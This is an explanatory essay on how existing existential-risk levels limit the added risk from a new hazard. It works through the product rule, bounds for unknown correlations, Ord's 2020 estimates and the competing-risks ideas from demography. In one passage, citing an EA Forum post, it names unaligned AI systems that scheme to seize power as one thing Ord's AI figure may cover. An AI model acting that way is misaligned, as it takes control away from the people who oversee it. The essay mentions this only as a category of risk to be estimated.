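# How much one more hazard can add to existential risk when catastrophe is already likely

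## Why existing dangers limit what a new danger can add

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a collapse of civilization with no recovery. People who study these events usually estimate the risk from each danger separately, with one figure for nuclear war and another for engineered pandemics. Adding the figures gives a reasonable estimate of the total risk when they are small, but overstates it when they are large, because humanity can lose its potential only once.

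Suppose humanity faces a 90% chance of existential catastrophe this century, and a new hazard appears that would have a 50% chance of causing one in a world with no other dangers. If the new hazard is independent of the existing ones, it raises the total to 95%, adding 5 percentage points. No hazard could add more than 10 points, because the chance of survival was only 10% to begin with. If the existing dangers amounted to 1% instead, the same hazard would add 49.5 points, nearly ten times as much.

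Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the century could go, and in 90 of them existing dangers cause a catastrophe whether or not anyone introduces the new hazard. The new hazard would be fatal in 50 of the 100, but 45 of those 50 end in catastrophe anyway. It therefore changes the outcome in only 5 cases, where humanity would otherwise have survived.

### The terms

Total risk is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe occurs in a stated period, such as a century. According to *Total existential risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the concept lets people compare specific dangers by how much each contributes to total risk.

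Background risk, written B, is the total risk from every danger other than the hazard under study, both natural and man-made. In the example, it is 90%. Standalone risk, written r, is the probability that the hazard would cause the catastrophe if no other hazard struck first. In the example, it is 50%. The hazard's added contribution is the total risk with it minus the total risk without it, which here is 95% minus 90%, or 5 percentage points. The ceiling is the largest added contribution that any hazard could make. It equals 1 − B, the chance of survival without the hazard.

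"The risk from engineered pandemics" can mean either the chance that they would cause a catastrophe on their own or the amount they add to the total risk. The distinction usually doesn't matter, because the two numbers are nearly equal when the background risk is low. But at a background risk of 90%, the first is ten times the second, so a speaker who switches between them can make the same hazard look small or large without saying anything false.

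The reasoning above treats catastrophe as a single yes-or-no outcome. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) justify this in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* by arguing that the stakes are so extreme that, once one such catastrophe has happened, further ones matter much less. If a pandemic had already caused human extinction, for example, an asteroid would have no people left to kill. Most risks are different. A household that has been burgled still has good reason to fear a flood, and its expected losses from the two simply add.

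Treating all existential catastrophes as equally bad is a simplification. The EA Forum entry defends it on the ground that they differ little in value from one another compared with how far they all fall short of a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. But the entry makes an exception for what it calls a hellish catastrophe, which creates disvalue on an astronomical scale as well as destroying that potential. Someone who thinks a new technology could cause such a catastrophe cannot take much comfort from a high background risk. That risk limits how much the technology can raise the probability of a catastrophe, but not how much worse it could make one that was coming anyway.

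### A limit that always holds and an estimate that may not

The two figures in the example, "at most 10" and "5", rest on very different grounds.

If the total risk is already 90%, a new hazard can add at most 10 percentage points, because no probability can exceed 100%. This limit holds however the hazards affect one another and however deadly the new one is, provided that the totals with and without the new hazard refer to the same outcome over the same period.

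The figure of 5 comes from the product rule, which estimates the added contribution as

r × (1 − B)

or, in the example, 50% of the 10% chance of survival. The rule requires the hazards to be independent, meaning that someone who learned that one of them would strike would have learned nothing about whether another would. It also requires the new hazard to leave the others as they were. For a hazard with a standalone risk of 50%, the rule gives these results:

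| Background risk | Ceiling (points) | Added contribution (points) | Total risk with the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 49.5 | 50.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 55% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 75% |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 95% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5 | 99.5% |

Independence is a strong assumption in this field. If a new technology proves fatal only where governments are incompetent, and the same incompetence lies behind most of the existing 90% risk, then every future in which the technology kills might be one that would have ended badly anyway. The technology would then add nothing. A hazard that is fatal in every future the other dangers spare would add the full 10 percentage points. With a background risk of 90%, a hazard with a standalone risk of 50% could therefore add anything from 0 to 10 points. With a background risk of 1%, it would add between 49 and 50 points, a range so narrow that hardly anyone would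 care where the true figure fell. The product rule's possible error, relative to the answer it gives, is therefore largest when background risk is high, which is when people most want to use the rule.

The product rule also assumes that a new hazard leaves the other dangers unchanged, which can fail just as easily. A new weapon might frighten governments into building more of the old ones, or a new technology might help detect pandemics early. The hazard's added contribution then includes its effect on the other dangers. It can even be negative, if the hazard removes more risk than it brings. Even with these effects, the contribution cannot exceed the probability that catastrophe would have been avoided without the new hazard.

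### Ord's account of combining risks

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, did much to popularize the idea. His book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys the catastrophes "from which we could never come back", in the words of its abstract. Chapter 6 covers how separate risks combine into a total, and Appendix D examines the less intuitive results.

Ord explained part of this reasoning in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He measures the importance of a danger by how many percentage points it contributes to total risk, which he finds by asking what would happen if one could press a button and make the danger go away. The question applies even to things that could not end humanity's prospects by themselves. Ord's example is war between great powers, which he calls a risk factor because it raises existential risk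 by making other hazards more likely or more deadly. He guessed that removing the prospect of such a war would eliminate about a tenth of the century's total risk. Since Ord put that total at one in six, war contributes about one in sixty, or somewhat more than a percentage point. A product rule applied to war's standalone risk would miss nearly all of that contribution.

Ord then warned that these contributions "don't have to add to one". They overlap, and each answer is correct only if nobody has pressed any of the other buttons.

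The running example has the same feature. Removing the new hazard lowers total risk by 5 points, from 95% to 90%. Removing the background dangers instead lowers it by 45 points, from 95% to 50%. Together these reductions come to 50 points, which is 45 less than the total risk. The difference is the probability that each source of danger would be enough to cause catastrophe on its own, so removing only one would not prevent it.

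Ord said that after one button has been pressed, the next may not "do what it says on the tin". For a risk factor, the next button achieves less than its label indicates. If war does its damage mainly by making some weapon more dangerous, abolishing war achieves little once the weapon is gone. The separate contributions of war and the weapon count many of the same futures twice, so adding them overstates the total. In the running example, by contrast, each hazard can cause catastrophe by itself, and the next button achieves more. Removing the new hazard lowers the total risk by 5 percentage points while the background risk stands at 90%, but by 50 points once the background risk is gone. Adding the separate contributions therefore understates the total.

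Existing dangers barely limit what a new one can add when all the risks are small. One illustration in the study by Elga and colleagues has three independent disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which together leave a survival chance of under 0.1%. By the product rule, the 57% disaster adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the combined risk from the other two. In an online discussion of the study, a reader named Vasco objected that these probabilities were wildly unrealistic. Vasco thought the real chance of surviving near-term extinction risks was close to 100%, in which case one may as well add the risks up. Elga agreed that the effect "makes very little difference" when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D.

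Vasco replied that the risks need not be close to zero, and that 10% is low enough. Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance raises the overall chance of survival by 10% more than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80% instead, the advantage is about 24%. Elga accepted that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each danger is above 90%.

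Ord's estimates support this. He gave artificial intelligence a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, within a total risk of one in six. If the 10% is a standalone risk and independent of the others, AI adds about 9.3 percentage points to the total. No estimate of AI risk is precise enough for the difference between 9.3 and 10 to be meaningful.

But Vasco's 10% threshold applies to a pair of risks, while the ceiling depends on the total background risk. Ten independent dangers of 10% each produce a background risk of about 65%, so an eleventh danger of 10% adds only 3.5 points. Risk also accumulates over time. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity could not survive many centuries at the present level of risk, and a risk of one in six per century compounds to about 84% over ten centuries. Someone who thinks each danger is modest may therefore still have to accept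 a low ceiling if there are many dangers or the period is long.

### Decisions that turn on the limit

The most contentious use of the idea is in deciding whether to accept a new danger. Accepting a technology with a standalone risk of 50% lowers the chance of survival by 49.5 percentage points if that chance would otherwise be 99%, but by only 5 points if it would otherwise be 10%. A world in great peril therefore has fewer points to lose from the gamble, but those 5 points are half of its remaining chance of survival. Much of the disagreement is about which of these facts should guide the choice. The usual reason for taking such a gamble is that the technology might reduce other dangers or do great good. For this reason, the EA Forum entry, following Ord, observes that total risk is a poor measure of a technology like AI. It includes the added danger but not the added potential.

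The limit also affects which danger to reduce first. In the running example, eliminating the background dangers raises the chance of survival nine times as much as eliminating the new hazard, although the background risk is less than twice the new hazard's standalone risk. Elga and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance of survival more than raising the 40% to 80%.

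Responsibility is harder to assign. Suppose two companies each build a machine that alone would carry a 90% risk of catastrophe, and there are no other dangers. If the machines are independent, the total risk is 99%, and either company can truthfully say that withdrawing would lower the total by only 9 points. If each company is responsible only for the risk it adds to the other's, the two together are responsible for just 18 of the 99 points, though they created all of the risk, and each can cite the other's recklessness to make its own look minor.

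## Stating the outcome, the period and the world without the hazard

Each of the two companies calculates that its machine adds 9 points because it assumes the other's machine will exist anyway. A government that could ban both machines would compare a world with both to a world with neither. The background risk in a world with neither is zero, so the machines together add 99 points. Both calculations are correct, but they use different worlds as the baseline.

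Anyone calculating how much risk a hazard adds has to specify what counts as the catastrophe, the period covered, and what the world would be like without the hazard. Changing any of these choices can create a low ceiling on the added risk or remove one. For example, Ord's estimate of one in six leaves 83 percentage points to add over one century, but only 16 over ten centuries at the same rate.

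### What counts as the catastrophe

The ceiling applies to a single event that either happens or doesn't. Suppose that a collapse of civilization this century is 90% likely, but that humanity would recover from nine collapses in ten. Only permanent collapses are existential catastrophes, so if there are no other dangers, existential risk is 9%. Now add a hazard that never causes a collapse but prevents half of the recoveries, such as a lingering disease that leaves survivors too weak to rebuild. Without the hazard, humanity would collapse and then recover in 81 of 100 equally likely futures, and the hazard prevents recovery in half of those 81.

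| Outcome | Without the hazard | With the hazard | Added contribution (points) | Ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 90% | 90% | 0 | 10 |
| Existential catastrophe | 9% | 49.5% | 40.5 | 91 |

If civilization is already 90% likely to collapse, a new hazard can raise the risk of collapse by at most 10 percentage points. It could raise existential risk by far more if civilization would otherwise have recovered from most of those collapses. But a hazard that made collapse certain would add only 1 point to existential risk if a tenth of the extra collapses were permanent.

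People sometimes repeat a published figure as if it measured a different outcome. Ord's one in six covers extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In a speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, a minister defined extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act" and gave Ord's one in six as the odds of it. A listener might then add more for collapse and dystopia, which the figure already includes, and so underestimate the most that another hazard could add to existential risk. The choice of outcome matters even more for a hazard such as a permanent worldwide tyranny that kills nobody, because it adds to existential risk without adding to the risk of extinction.

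### Outcomes that differ in badness

If a hazard can make a catastrophe worse, the change in the catastrophe's probability doesn't measure all of the harm, even when the event is well chosen. Suppose that 90 futures in 100 end in extinction and 10 go well, and that a new technology turns 45 of the extinctions into futures of permanent mass suffering. Existential risk is 90% with or without the technology. But if a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a future of mass suffering −1, the expected value falls from 0.1 to −0.35. If a future of mass suffering is worth −10, the expected value falls to −4.4.

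One remedy is to treat each level of badness as a separate event. In this example, the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction was already 90%, so the technology could add at most 10 percentage points, and it adds none. The chance of an outcome worse than extinction was zero, so the technology could add up to 100 points, and it adds 45.

The futures in which humanity survives can also differ in value. According to the EA Forum entry on total risk, Ord has pointed out that some dangers are more likely to arise in worlds with high potential. Suppose humanity survives in 10 futures out of 100, one worth 91 and the other nine worth 1 each. A hazard that strikes only the most capable civilizations might destroy just the best future. It would add 1 point of risk out of a possible 10 but remove 91% of the expected value. A hazard that destroyed five of the futures worth 1 would add 5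 points and remove 5% of the expected value. Ranking by percentage points would wrongly treat the second hazard as worse, even though the first removes far more value.

### The world without the hazard

Nobody can observe the world without the hazard, so anyone estimating the risk in that world has to imagine it. Demographers do something similar when they estimate how long people would live if a disease disappeared. They set the death rate from that disease to zero and leave every other death rate unchanged. According to *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, a study of ten Latin American countries, the results are a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast. Removing a hazard could also change the other risks. In a world without engineered pandemics, people might have spent less on vaccines, and natural pandemics would then be more dangerous than they are now.

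A baseline must also specify whether it includes people's efforts to protect themselves. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* allow for a serious human response to the growing risks, and he says they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, the comparison gives a risk of one in three without the response and one in six with it. The most a new hazard could add is then 67 percentage points without the response and 83 with it.

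Either baseline can be reasonable, but mixing them is not. Suppose total risk would be 35% with a new technology and sensible precautions against every danger. Without the technology, it would be 17% if people took precautions against the other dangers, and 33% under business as usual. With precautions in both cases, the technology adds 18 points. A developer who compared 35% with 33% would find an increase of only 2 points, because that comparison includes the precautions only in the case with the technology.

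An estimate must also define which dangers count as part of the hazard. Ord puts the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at one in ten. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), a post on the EA Forum, lists five things this might cover, ranging from systems that scheme to seize power to systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner, or that upset the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect. MichaelA couldn't tell whether the one in ten covers all five or only some. If it covers only systems that seize power, the background risk should include a dictator's misuse of obedient AI, because that danger remains in the world "without the hazard".

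Estimates of background risk can change even when the danger itself does not. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk on how the risks had changed since his book, Ord describes two reasons the estimated risk from climate change fell. First, carbon emissions are no longer on course for the worst of the standard scenarios. Ord credits this partly to human action, which made the risk lower than it would otherwise have been. Second, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming look less likely, although the climate was as sensitive as before. Ord calls the first effect causal and the second evidential.

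The risk a hazard adds is a causal quantity, the difference between total risk with the hazard and without it, judged on the same evidence. Comparing estimates made before and after a piece of news can be very misleading. Suppose observers put total risk at 40% and then learn that a government has secretly built a new weapon. They conclude that governments are far more reckless than they had believed, that the background risk was 90% all along, and that the weapon raises the total to 95%. Their estimate has risen by 55 points, but the weapon accounts for only 5 of them and could not have accounted for more than 10, because the background risk was already 90%.

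### Striking alone and striking first

"The risk from" a hazard may also mean the chance that the hazard actually causes the catastrophe, which differs from both its standalone risk and its added contribution. Statisticians met the same problem in studying causes of death, because a person may have several diseases that would each eventually be fatal but can die of only one. Standalone risk is what they call a net probability, the chance that a cause would kill someone if it were the only danger. They call the chance that the cause actually kills the person its crude probability.

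In the running example, there are 45 futures out of 100 in which either the new hazard or the background dangers would be enough to cause the catastrophe. If each is equally likely to strike first in those futures, the figures are:

| Measure | New hazard | Background dangers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net probability | 50% | 90% | 140% |
| Crude probability | 27.5% | 67.5% | 95% |
| Added contribution (points) | 5 | 45 | 50 |

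Only the crude probabilities sum to the total risk, so they are the natural figures for dividing that total among its causes. But they depend on the order in which the hazards strike. The new hazard's crude probability would be 50% if it always struck first and 5% if it always struck last, while its added contribution would be 5 points in both cases. A forecaster who attributes 27.5 points of the total to the new hazard may be right, but removing it would lower the total by only 5 points.

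Demographers call a version of this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber. In the 1970s, cancer caused about 18% of deaths in the United States, so one might expect a cure to reduce deaths by 18%. One might equally expect it to make no difference in the long run, because everyone dies eventually and more people would die of heart disease instead. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated*, showed that the effect of a cure depends on how soon the people saved would die of something else.

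If a cure for cancer prevented 30,000 cancer deaths in a month, only about 24 of the people saved would die of another cause before the month was out, so total deaths that month would fall by almost 30,000. Over a whole lifetime, the chance of dying is 100% with or without cancer, so cancer can't add to it. The lifetime chance of dying is therefore a useless measure of what a cure achieves, even though the cure is worth having.

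Life expectancy is a better outcome to use. Keyfitz calculated that eliminating cancer would add 2.265 years to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates, an increase of about 3%. The official *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013) similarly show that eliminating cancer would have added only a little over three years to life expectancy, even though an American had a 22% chance of dying of it.

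The choice of measure still affects how such findings sound. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cancer will kill 30.7 million Americans between 2030 and 2064, with a loss of 380 million years of life. Preventing all of these deaths would give those people about 12 more years each, on average, before they died of something else.

Keyfitz's calculation assumes that the causes of death are independent. He expected that people saved from cancer would be more prone to other diseases than the rest of the population, so he treated the results as an upper limit. He added that if cancer and heart disease were just different ways in which ageing cells fail, eradicating either might make little difference.

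Records of who died, when and of what can't show whether causes of death are linked. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that for any pattern of crude probabilities, however strongly linked the causes behind it, some set of fully independent causes would produce exactly the same pattern. A model that assumes independence can therefore always fit the records perfectly, so its fit is no evidence that the assumption is true.

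Tsiatis gives an example with two linked causes of death. The chance that an individual would hold out against one cause beyond age t₁ and against the other beyond age t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.1t₁t₂)

where age is in arbitrary units. The last term links the causes, so that individuals who could resist one for a long time tend to succumb early to the other. With both causes at work, only 2% of individuals live past age 5. Without the second cause, 61% would. An analyst who had perfect records but assumed independence would put that figure at 17%. The analyst would conclude that the second cause could not possibly add more than 17 points to the risk of dying by age 5, when it really adds 59. The error lies in the estimate of background risk, not in the ceiling.

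Engineers have the same difficulty with machines. *The Identifiability Problem for Repairable Systems Subject to Competing Risks* (Bedford and Lindqvist, 2004) notes that records of when a system failed and which part failed can be used to work out the risk from each part only with assumptions that the data cannot test. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) shows that, under certain conditions, data on individuals' characteristics, such as whether they smoke, can be used to recover the net probabilities. But that takes many individuals who differ from one another, and humanity has a single history, in which no existential catastrophe has yet happened. Anyone who claims that two existential hazards are independent therefore has to argue from how the hazards work.

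### Questions to ask of a published estimate

- What counts as the catastrophe, and by what date? MichaelA compared Ord's figures with an informal survey from 2008 and found them broadly similar. But the survey asked about extinction and lesser disasters before 2100, while Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophes over a century that ends around 2120. Subtracting one from the other would not give anything's added contribution.

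- Which dangers does the total include? Ord allows one in 30 for man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, which is more than 30 times the estimate for nuclear war. A total that covered only known dangers would leave this out and make the ceiling about 3 points too high.

- Does the estimate assume that people will respond to the dangers?

- Is "the risk from" a hazard its standalone risk, the chance that it strikes first, or the amount by which removing it would lower the total? The product rule needs the standalone risk. Applying the rule to an added contribution would discount the hazard twice for the same background risk.

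- If the estimate has changed, did the danger change or only the evidence?

- How far out could the estimate be? Ord warns that each of the book's estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA suspects that even this range is too narrow. When background risk is low, such errors barely move the ceiling. If the true figure is 3% instead of 1%, the ceiling falls from 99 points to 97. When background risk is high, a much smaller error matters far more. If someone puts it at 90% and the truth is 97%, the ceiling is 3 points instead of 10.

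## Calculating the added contribution and its limits

With the outcome, the period and the baseline fixed, the ceiling takes one line to prove. Let N be the event that the new hazard would be enough to cause the catastrophe, and O the event that the other dangers would be. If the new hazard leaves the others as they were, then

added contribution = P(N or O) − P(O) = P(N and not O) ≤ P(not O) = 1 − B

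The inequality holds because the futures in which only the new hazard would be fatal are among those that the other dangers spare.

If the hazard increases or reduces the other dangers, the middle step no longer holds, but the ceiling still does because total risk can't exceed 100%. Total risk also can't fall below zero, so nothing can reduce it by more than B. In the running example, where B is 90%, a new technology could change total risk by anything from −90 percentage points, if it removed every danger and brought none of its own, to +10.

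### The product rule for one hazard and for many

The product rule follows from the same line. If N and O are independent, the probability of "N and not O" is the probability of N times the probability of "not O", or r × (1 − B).

The arithmetic is easier to follow in terms of survival. Without the new hazard, humanity survives with probability 1 − B. An independent hazard multiplies that by 1 − r. In the running example, 10% becomes 10% × 50%, or 5%. Each further independent hazard multiplies the chance of survival again, so for n hazards with standalone risks r₁ to rₙ,

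total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

In symbols, the total risk is 1 − Π(1 − rᵢ). For example, three hazards of 50% each leave a 12.5% chance of survival, so the total risk is 87.5%. If we add them one at a time, the total rises by 50 percentage points, then 25, then 12.5. The order doesn't change the total, but a hazard looks much more dangerous when it is counted earlier. To find how much a hazard adds to the world as it is, we have to count it last, which gives 12.5 points for each of the three.

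Researchers who build causal models call this formula noisy-OR. It is an "OR" because any one cause can produce the effect alone, and "noisy" because a cause may be present without producing it. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013) describes noisy-OR as the most commonly used model of causes that act independently, and cites work on it going back to 1961.

*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) sets out two conditions for using the noisy-OR model. Each cause must have some probability of being sufficient to produce the effect when all the others are absent, and that probability must stay the same when other causes are present. In one of the paper's examples, a full description of how an effect depends on its causes takes 54 numbers, while an extended noisy-OR takes 10. The reduction would be greater for existential risk. Ord's *The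 Precipice* lists ten categories of identified danger, and stating the chance of catastrophe for every combination of them would take 1,024 numbers, most of which nobody could estimate.

The same paper recommends including a base rate for "all other causes", because no model lists everything that could produce the effect. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers serves as that base rate.

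The second condition fails when hazards are deadlier together than apart. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects it would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Suppose a war and a pandemic would each have a 1% chance of causing extinction by itself. If both happened, noisy-OR would put the risk at 1.99%, however badly the war had damaged hospitals and food supplies. If the real risk from both were 30%, the pandemic would add 29 percentage points to the risk from the war.

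### Limits when the links are unknown

Often nobody knows whether two hazards are independent. We can still calculate how far the added contribution could be from the product rule's result, provided that the new hazard leaves the others unchanged and the combination is no deadlier than its parts.

The unknown quantity is the overlap, the probability that both the new hazard and the other dangers would be enough to cause the catastrophe. The added contribution is r minus the overlap. The overlap can't be larger than r or larger than B, because it is part of both. It also can't be smaller than r + B − 1, because otherwise the total risk would exceed 100%. These facts give

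max(0, r − B) ≤ added contribution ≤ min(r, 1 − B)

The limits are a case of the Fréchet bounds, which are implicit in George Boole's work on logic from the 1850s and which Maurice Fréchet derived explicitly in 1935. In the running example, the overlap is between 40% and 50%, so the new hazard adds between 0 and 10 percentage points.

| Standalone risk | Background risk | Lowest contribution (points) | Product rule (points) | Highest contribution (points) |
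|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 49 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 50% | 90% | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The gap between the lowest and highest contributions equals the smallest of r, 1 − r, B and 1 − B. It is widest when both risks are near 50% and approaches zero as either nears 0% or 100%. The last row shows that a sufficiently deadly hazard must add some risk even in a very dangerous world. If it would be fatal in 95 futures out of 100, at least five of those must be among the ten in which the other dangers are not fatal.

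When both risks are 10%, the product rule gives an added contribution of 9 percentage points, close to the maximum of 10 that would apply if the hazards never overlapped. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the highest possible answer, though people who work with low risks sometimes treat it as a neutral midpoint. If the hazards strongly tend to be fatal in the same futures, the true contribution is much smaller.

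None of these bounds applies to the war and the pandemic, because the pandemic added 29 times its standalone risk. When hazards can make each other worse, only the ceiling still applies.

### Ord's estimates as a worked example

Ord published a table of risk estimates in 2020 for the following hundred years. The estimates are now historical because some of the risks have changed, but the table covers more dangers than most, and its realistic numbers show how the formulas behave.

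The largest entry is unaligned AI, at one in ten. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers are one in 30 each. A group of other man-made dangers is one in 50, and according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, it includes dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are one in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics and supervolcanoes are one in 10,000 each. Asteroids and comets come to one in a million, and exploding stars to one in a billion.

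These estimates add up to 19.0%. If they are standalone risks and independent, they combine to 17.8%. Ord's stated total is one in six, or 16.7%. He may simply have rounded, since one in six is the closest "one in something" to 17.8%, or he may expect some of the dangers to overlap. If they overlapped as much as possible, so that AI would also ruin every future ruined by a lesser danger, the total would be 10%.

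The next table shows how much some of the hazards add to existential risk. The background risk in each row combines all the other entries, treated as independent.

| Hazard | Ord's figure | Ceiling (points) | Product rule (points) | Range if the link is unknown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 91 | 9.1 | 1.3 to 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 85 | 2.8 | 0 to 3.3 |
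| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 84 | 1.7 | 0 to 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 82 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.1 |

AI adds 9.1 percentage points here, slightly less than the 9.3 that follows from the stated total of one in six. Its contribution could be at most 91 points, so this limit hardly matters. Under the product rule, overlap with other dangers reduces AI's figure by only 9%, but it reduces the figures for the other hazards in the table by 15% to 18% because AI makes up most of their background risk.

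The link between AI and the other dangers could matter more than the ceiling. AI's contribution would fall to 1.3 points if AI were fatal in every future that the other dangers would ruin anyway. Such a complete overlap would be an extraordinary coincidence, but a partial overlap is easy to imagine, and it would reduce AI's contribution by more than the drop from 10 to 9.1 points.

Errors in the estimates matter most. With Ord's threefold margin of error, the figure for AI could be from 3.3% to 30%, so AI would add between 3 and 27 percentage points if the other figures are right. Even if every entry in the table should be three times as high, the total would be about 47%, and the risk from everything except AI would be about 25%. AI would then add 23 points out of a possible 75.

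### When simple addition is good enough

The sum of standalone risks is never lower than the true total risk, as long as the hazards don't make each other deadlier. If the hazards are also independent, the sum can overstate the total by only a limited amount. Because 1 − r is never more than e⁻ʳ, independent risks that sum to S combine to at least 1 − e⁻ˢ.

| Sum of the risks | Lowest possible total if independent | Largest possible error (points) |
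|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 18.1% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 39.3% | 10.7 |
| 100% | 63.2% | 36.8 |

When the sum S is small, the largest error is about S²/2. The table applies no matter how small each separate risk is. For example, a hundred independent risks of 1% combine to about 63%.

Using a hazard's own risk, r, as its added contribution instead of r × (1 − B), where B is the background risk, overstates that contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − B). This factor is 1.11 at a background risk of 10%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. It reaches 3, the size of the error that Ord allows for in each estimate, at a background risk of 67%. Below that level, uncertainty about the hazard itself is likely to matter more than the error from not applying the product rule.

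### How close the world is to the ceiling

Natural hazards pose so little extinction risk that they barely limit how much another hazard can add. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000, or less than about one in 8,700 per century. The review also cites risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the survival record is little guide to how a natural disaster would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. But a background risk of 50% or 90% could only come from dangers that humanity has created, and most of those have no comparable record.

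Estimates of these dangers differ enormously. Vasco Grilo, who objected to the high probabilities in Elga's example, puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion. That is about one in 1.7 billion per century, more than a million times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same cause. Grilo thinks the existential risk is even lower, because another intelligent species would probably evolve if humans died out. On this view, the product rule is unnecessary. Estimates for engineered pandemics also conflict. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's one in 30 with the view of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who consider extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but don't rule it out.

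Group forecasts fall between the extremes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of a 2022 tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a lesser catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%.

More recent figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Assuming AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years at 15% from any cause by 2100, and 10% from AI. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%,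 and nine said 70% or more.

| Estimate | Outcome | Total risk | Ceiling for a further hazard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 99 |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 94 |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI advances rapidly | Over 10% of people killed within five years, by 2100 | 15% | 85 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 16.7% | 83 |
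| Existential risk field, 2026 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 75 |
| Existential risk field, 2026 (nine highest) | The same | 70% or more | 30 or less |

The rows cover different outcomes, so each ceiling applies only to the event in its own row. The respondents to the February survey chose to work on these dangers, which makes high estimates more likely. Even so, their median is 25%, which leaves room for another hazard to add up to 75 percentage points. A hazard independent of the rest would add 75% of its standalone risk. Total risk is already close to 100% only if the nine respondents with the highest estimates are right.

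The mean answer in that survey was 34%, higher than the median because some respondents gave very high estimates. Someone who gives every respondent's view equal weight should use the mean, because each extra point of background risk lowers the ceiling by one point. The mean gives a ceiling of 66 points, compared with 75 for the median.

Such totals may be too high, because people who compare many threats tend to overestimate the one they rank first. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. AI accounts for more than half the total in Ord's table, so a large overestimate of its risk would inflate the total almost as much. The totals may also be too low, because a list can include only the risks its author has thought of. Ord points out that scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the risks in *The Precipice*. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938, for example.

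Many of the best-known figures cover only AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It also cites estimates of 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Total risk must be at least as high as the risk from AI, so if Hubinger is right, a danger unrelated to AI can add at most 90 percentage points to the risk of extinction over the decade.

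But these figures do not limit how much risk AI itself adds, because the background risk for AI excludes AI. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 95% chance of destroying humanity's future and that everything else together has a 5% chance. An asteroid could then add less than 5 percentage points to the total risk, while AI could add up to 95, and would add about 90 if AI risk is independent of the other risks. Someone who expects catastrophe mainly because of AI therefore cannot use that expectation to argue that AI adds little risk.

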